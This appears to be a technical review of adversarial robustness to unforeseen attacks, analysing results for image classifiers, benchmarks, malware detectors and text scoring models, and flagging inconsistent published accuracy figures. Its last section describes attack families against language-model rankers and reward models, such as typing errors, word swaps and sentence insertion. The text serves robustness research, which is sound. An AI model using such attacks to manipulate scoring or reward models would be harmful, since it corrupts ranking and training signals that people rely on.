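| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 74.24 | 48.62 | 33.07 | 24.59 | 19.91 | 48.62 | 13.35 |

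Before taking the union, only the pair of ℓ2 balls and the pair of ℓ∞ balls are nested. In each of the other six pairs, neither set contains the other.

Dai and colleagues' main results come from a single seed. The ℓ2-trained network classified 66.65% of pictures correctly under S but only 0.76% once StAdv was added, and regularisation raised the second figure to 34.40%. Over three seeds, the regularised figure has a standard deviation of 5.27 points, so another run could easily give 29% or 39%. Either would still be a clear improvement on 0.76%.

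For the ℓ∞-trained network, regularisation raised the accuracy under all the attacks from 2.16% to 13.35% and lowered the accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.01% to 74.24%. The regularised network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 44% of the pictures it receives. For the ℓ2-trained network, the threshold is about 24%. Regularisation did not improve the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy against ℓ2 changes of size 1.

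Measured accuracy may not fall when the threat model becomes strictly larger. On ImageNette, an unregularised ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 49.63% under S. Its accuracy stayed the same when Dai and colleagues added ℓ2 changes of up to 1, so the attack found no picture that the model got right under S and wrong under the union. The union is strictly larger than S because an ℓ2 change of 1 can move one colour value across its whole range. But a 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and spreading that change evenly over them moves each by less than one brightness step.

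The reverse pair was far more damaging. Adding ℓ∞ changes of 12/255 reduced an ℓ2-trained network's accuracy on the same data set from 84.99% under S to 0.00%. Both adversaries are unforeseen under the definition, which does not account for how much harm they can do.

Regularisation also helped networks trained on StAdv or Recolor, mainly against larger budgets of the same attack. With training on Recolor at a bound of 0.04, regularisation raised accuracy at 0.06 from 21.75% to 66.02%, but accuracy under the union of Recolor and StAdv rose only from 0.00% to 0.20%. Robustness to larger colour shifts evidently did almost nothing against shifted pixels. If the bounds alone define the sets, the Recolor set at 0.06 contains the one at 0.04, while neither Recolor nor StAdv contains the other.

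MAX training uses all the target attacks, so its results suggest how much a designer could gain by knowing the targets. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with MAX training reached 27.23% accuracy under the union of the four attacks. The regularised networks reached 11.27% when trained only on the ℓ2 ball and 10.58% when trained only on the ℓ∞ ball. The difference was smaller on ImageNette, where MAX training reached 37.25% and the regularised ℓ∞-trained network reached 31.03%.

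### Recolor figures that cannot all be right

The comparison with MAX training contradicts the main results. In the main results, the regularised ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 classifies 67.30% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under S ∪ Recolor, but in the comparison it classifies only 60.07% correctly under Recolor alone. Any picture classified correctly under the union must also be classified correctly under Recolor, so the first figure should be at most 60.07%. Both numbers are in the appendix of the published conference paper.

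The table compares the two sets of results for the regularised ResNet-18 models.

| Data set | S | Accuracy under S | Under S ∪ Recolor | Under Recolor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 67.38 | 67.30 | 60.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.84 | 48.84 | 47.38 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2, 0.5 | 83.08 | 75.26 | 44.99 |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 50.80 | 50.80 | 64.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 38.26 | 36.96 | 18.98 |
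| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 25.04 | 24.95 | 24.01 |

Only the fourth row is consistent. The worst case is the ℓ2-trained network on ImageNette, where the union figure is 30 points too high. Of the eight regularised networks that appear in both comparisons, six break the rule for both Recolor and StAdv, by up to 2.5 points.

Dai and colleagues say that the second set of figures covers only the target, without S. The accuracies in the second set are lower, whereas leaving out S would explain higher ones. The most likely explanation is that the main results used a weaker Recolor search or a smaller bound. The networks seem to be the same, because their accuracies on unaltered images match exactly, and the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table differ by no more than 0.05 points under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

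If the Recolor bound was the same both times, the lower figures are the ones to use, since every failure an attack finds is real. The StAdv result for the ℓ2-trained network then drops from 34.40% to at most 32.15%, still far above 0.76%. The effect of regularisation on Recolor is harder to judge. It appeared to raise accuracy under S ∪ Recolor from 66.52% to 67.30%, but the unregularised network was measured only once, and a stronger search might have lowered its accuracy by much more than seven points.

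### Weak attacks and choices made on the test set

The number of search steps in an attack can affect measured robustness more than the choice of defence does. Dai and colleagues trained one network on Recolor with a 10-step search. Its accuracy under Recolor was 86.62% when they tested it with 10 steps, but 39.11% with 100. The network had learned to resist the short search rather than the threat model as a whole. With regularisation, accuracy at 100 steps was 72.92%.

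Measured accuracy under perceptual attacks depends just as heavily on the attack algorithm. For the regularised ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, accuracy under the union of S and a perceptual ball of radius 0.5 was 24.21% with PPGD and 4.12% with LPA. Both algorithms search the same ball, so the true accuracy is at most 4.12%.

The ℓp results are more reliable than those for StAdv and Recolor because they come from Croce and Hein's package of four attacks, and the other two have no comparable check. For the same network and ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, the first three attacks successively reduced accuracy to 18.23%, 14.73% and 13.43%. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients and found no further failures, which is decent evidence that regularisation hasn't merely hidden the gradients that the other attacks follow.

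Dai and colleagues also evaluated each network at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. If they measured that accuracy under S, selecting the epoch this way makes the figures for S slightly too high and probably affects the union figures less. A bias of a point or two would not explain an 11-point gain, but it could change the result of a close comparison between two defences.

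The choice of λ matters more. If a designer who knows only S picks the λ with the highest accuracy under S, the single-seed results for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 lead to λ = 0.3, with 49.28% under S and 8.28% under all the attacks. The main results use λ = 0.5, with 48.84% and 12.59%, though accuracy on unaltered pictures is lower (72.91% instead of 79.36%). A third of the 12.59% therefore depends on a setting that accuracy under S would not have selected. Tuning λ on StAdv would break the knowledge-set rule, because it uses StAdv to choose the model.

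### Benchmarks with many attacks

Four extra attacks are a small sample of what an adversary might try. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark from the 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has eight core attacks at set levels of distortion: Gabor noise, snow, pixel, JPEG, elastic, wood, glitch and kaleidoscope.

Its score is an average over the attacks, which can hide a nearly total failure. In the 2025 paper on continual training, Dai and colleagues tested an ℓ2-trained network on these eight attacks and on ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor. Its accuracy on the eight core attacks ranged from 14.99% for pixel to 80.30% for glitch and averaged 49.6%. Its accuracy under the union of all twelve attacks was 0.10%, and StAdv alone reduced accuracy to 0.79%.

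*MultiRobustBench*, the 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The nine types are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, Recolor, StAdv, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks and LPIPS-bounded changes.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the main score compares a model with a specialist. For an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

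100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc(h, P) is the accuracy of the model h under P and acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any available model could achieve. Nobody knows the second number, so the benchmark uses the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks that trained on P itself. A model with 30% accuracy on an attack where the specialists reach 60% scores 50. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the attacks and another by their lowest.

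The highest average was 67.76, for a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data. The highest worst-case score was only 3.30, for perceptual adversarial training with variation regularisation. Since acc*(P) is at most 100%, that model's accuracy must be 3.3% or less on at least one attack. A program that labelled every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" would be useless, but it would be right on 10% of them under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, higher than that of any model on this leaderboard. The comparison shows roughly how far these defences were from resisting an attacker who can choose the attack.

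Even 3.30 may be flattering, because an adversary who can choose a different attack for each picture may do more damage.

The second metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. It is the largest ratio of the change in the model's accuracy to the difference in the specialists' error across pairs of attacks. A pair counts only if the specialists' error rates differ by at most three percentage points and at least one of the two attacks was known to the learner. The published values run from 1.75 to 5,823 among the top three models on the two leaderboards. The ratio can reach the thousands because the denominator can be tiny. If two attacks differ by 0.01 points in difficulty and the model's accuracy differs by 50 points, the ratio is 5,000. A single pair of unrelated attacks with nearly equal difficulty can therefore determine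 the score, so it is a poor measure of how smoothly robustness declines as the attack budget grows.

Advice from research on single attacks did not always hold for many attacks. In Dai and colleagues' tests of perceptual adversarial training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the models became less robust to elastic warping. Training with a million synthetic images raised the average score to 69.14 but had little effect on the worst-case score.

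The 180 attacks include every relation between S and T. For a model trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, attacks with smaller ℓ2 budgets are foreseen, those with larger budgets are unforeseen, and attacks such as StAdv are incomparable. A single average over all 180 attacks combines the model's robustness to these three kinds.

### Continual training in 2025

In the 2025 experiments, the defender could update the model. Dai and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of 0.5, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and Recolor one at a time, fine-tuning for ten epochs after each. The table shows results for Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method, which picks one known attack for each batch and favours those that still cause high losses. "Regularised" means with adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises how far an attack can move the model's logits from those of the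 unaltered picture. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Latest attack learned | Version | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union of known attacks | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | plain | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 | 1.24 |
| ℓ2 | regularised | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 31.27 |
| StAdv | plain | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 | 13.80 |
| StAdv | regularised | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 15.29 |
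| ℓ∞ | plain | 67.30 | 48.07 | 33.38 | 62.52 | 28.96 | 28.63 |
| ℓ∞ | regularised | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 35.52 |
| Recolor | plain | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 29.44 |
| Recolor | regularised | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 34.92 |

Judged by inclusion, the "known attacks" column always measures robustness to a foreseen adversary, because the target equals the union of the threat models used in training. The last column measures robustness to an unforeseen adversary until the model has trained on Recolor, and to a foreseen one after that.

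The second row is the most impressive. After training on ℓ2 changes alone, the regularised network had an accuracy of 31.27% under all four attacks, compared with 1.24% without regularisation. (The 2022 figures for all four attacks are lower partly because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets were larger and the network was smaller.)

Adding StAdv to S then made this network less robust to the larger target. Its accuracy under all four attacks fell from 31.27% to 15.29%, mostly because its accuracy under ℓ∞ changes fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. Testing on the known attacks did not reveal this loss. A defender who patches a model against each new attack could therefore be making it more vulnerable to the next one.

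Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone caused more forgetting. Fine-tuning the plain network on StAdv reduced its ℓ2 accuracy from 69.70% to 45.45%, and fine-tuning it on ℓ∞ changes reduced its StAdv accuracy from 54.50% to 11.17%. With regularisation, these accuracies dropped from 69.84% to 62.22% and from 61.50% to 47.33%.

MAX training from scratch on all four attacks gave a union accuracy of 37.44% and took 61 hours. Regularised sequential training gave 34.92% and took 27 hours. Training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, so sequential training mainly saves time. The StAdv and Recolor tests used 20 search steps, which is not many given how far the accuracy of the 2022 Recolor-trained network fell when the number of steps rose from 10 to 100.

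In the test with twelve attacks, regularisation raised union accuracy from 0.10% to 5.94% for the ℓ2-trained network and from 1.31% to 5.52% for an ℓ∞-trained one, which is still low. A penalty based on random noise instead of a search raised the ℓ∞-trained network's union accuracy more, to 8.36%, but its accuracy under S fell from 50.98% to 40.59%, so a designer who checked only S would have rejected that version.

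Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned ImageNette models on 144 pairs of an initial attack and a new one, using twelve types for each. Regularising the fine-tuning raised the union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points when a StAdv-trained model was fine-tuned on the kaleidoscope attack. Random noise often lowered it during fine-tuning. The twelve pairs that repeat an attack type were meant to be nested, with a larger budget for the second attack. (For ℓ2, the paper lists a radius of 1 for both, which would make the two threat models equal.) Most of the other 132 pairs are probably incomparable. In all 144, however, the model trains on both attacks before the test, so the union accuracy measures robustness to a foreseen adversary.

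### Malware detectors in 2026

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) provides a cleaner test of nested threat models. It examines a detector that turns Windows programs into images, classifies them with a ResNet-18, and retrains every month because malware keeps changing. Li and colleagues defended the detector against two attacks. PGD changes every pixel of the image by up to 2/255 or 8/255, and MalGuise rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does.

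The attack success rate is the share of detected malware that escapes detection after the attack. To compare detectors fairly, Li and colleagues counted only malware that all nine detectors had caught before the attack. The figures below are for their strongest PGD defence, except in the MalGuise rows, which cover all defences of the type named.

| Training attack | Test attack | Relation of T to S | Attack success rate |
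|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | equal, so foreseen | 2% to 5% |
| PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | larger, so unforeseen | 70% |
| PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | equal, so foreseen | 9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | smaller, so foreseen | generally lower than with training at 2/255 |
| MalGuise | PGD, either budget | incomparable | 100% |
| PGD, either budget | MalGuise | incomparable | mostly no better than the undefended detector's 13% |

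The 70% and 9% were measured with the detector set to flag 2% of harmless programs. The tests used 20 PGD steps and the training used five, so the attack had a stronger search as well as a larger budget. But the detectors trained at 8/255 also faced 20 steps and held up well, which suggests the larger budget was the main cause. This agrees with the 2026 study across a continuum of threat levels, where robustness learned at one budget generalised poorly to others.

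The classification of the MalGuise pairs is inferred from how the attacks work. PGD can change every pixel slightly, which rewriting a program would hardly ever do. MalGuise inserts new instructions and can make the file up to 5% larger, which should change some pixels by far more than 8/255. Li and colleagues tested the two attacks separately and did not report a result for their union. For the detectors trained on MalGuise, that result is known anyway, because PGD alone defeats them every time.

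PGD is a less realistic threat here than MalGuise, because an altered image may not correspond to a working program. Some months also had small evaluation sets, with as few as 54 malware samples at the strictest detection threshold. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt a jump from 9% to 70%.

### Text scoring models in 2026

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies language models that score text, such as search models that rank passages and reward models that rate a chatbot's answers during its training. Scores make failure easy to define. For example, an attack on a search model succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks above the relevant one.

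Tamber and colleagues trained models on one family of attacks and tested them on others. The families included typing errors, gradient-guided word swaps, and inserted unrelated sentences. Training on one family often failed to protect against the rest. Combining several kinds of training made the models robust to a broader range of attacks and improved them at their ordinary task. In some cases, it protected against an attack better than training on that attack alone.

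The names of attack families don't reliably show whether one threat model includes another here. Training made its edits in a single step, while the tests allowed up to 512 steps and examined 256 candidate texts at each. A model trained and tested on typing errors therefore faces a much larger set of texts in testing than in training, and if the kinds of edit are the same, the adversary is unforeseen. Sentence insertion and word swaps are incomparable if the swaps leave the length of the text unchanged.

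The combined training included typing errors, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text and small changes to the numerical representations of words. Of the attack families tested, only swaps suggested by a second language model were left out of training. Like gradient-guided swaps, these replace words or parts of words, so a single swap may produce a text that the gradient-guided method could also have produced. Good results on them are therefore weaker evidence of robustness to a new kind of attack than one might assume from the different name.
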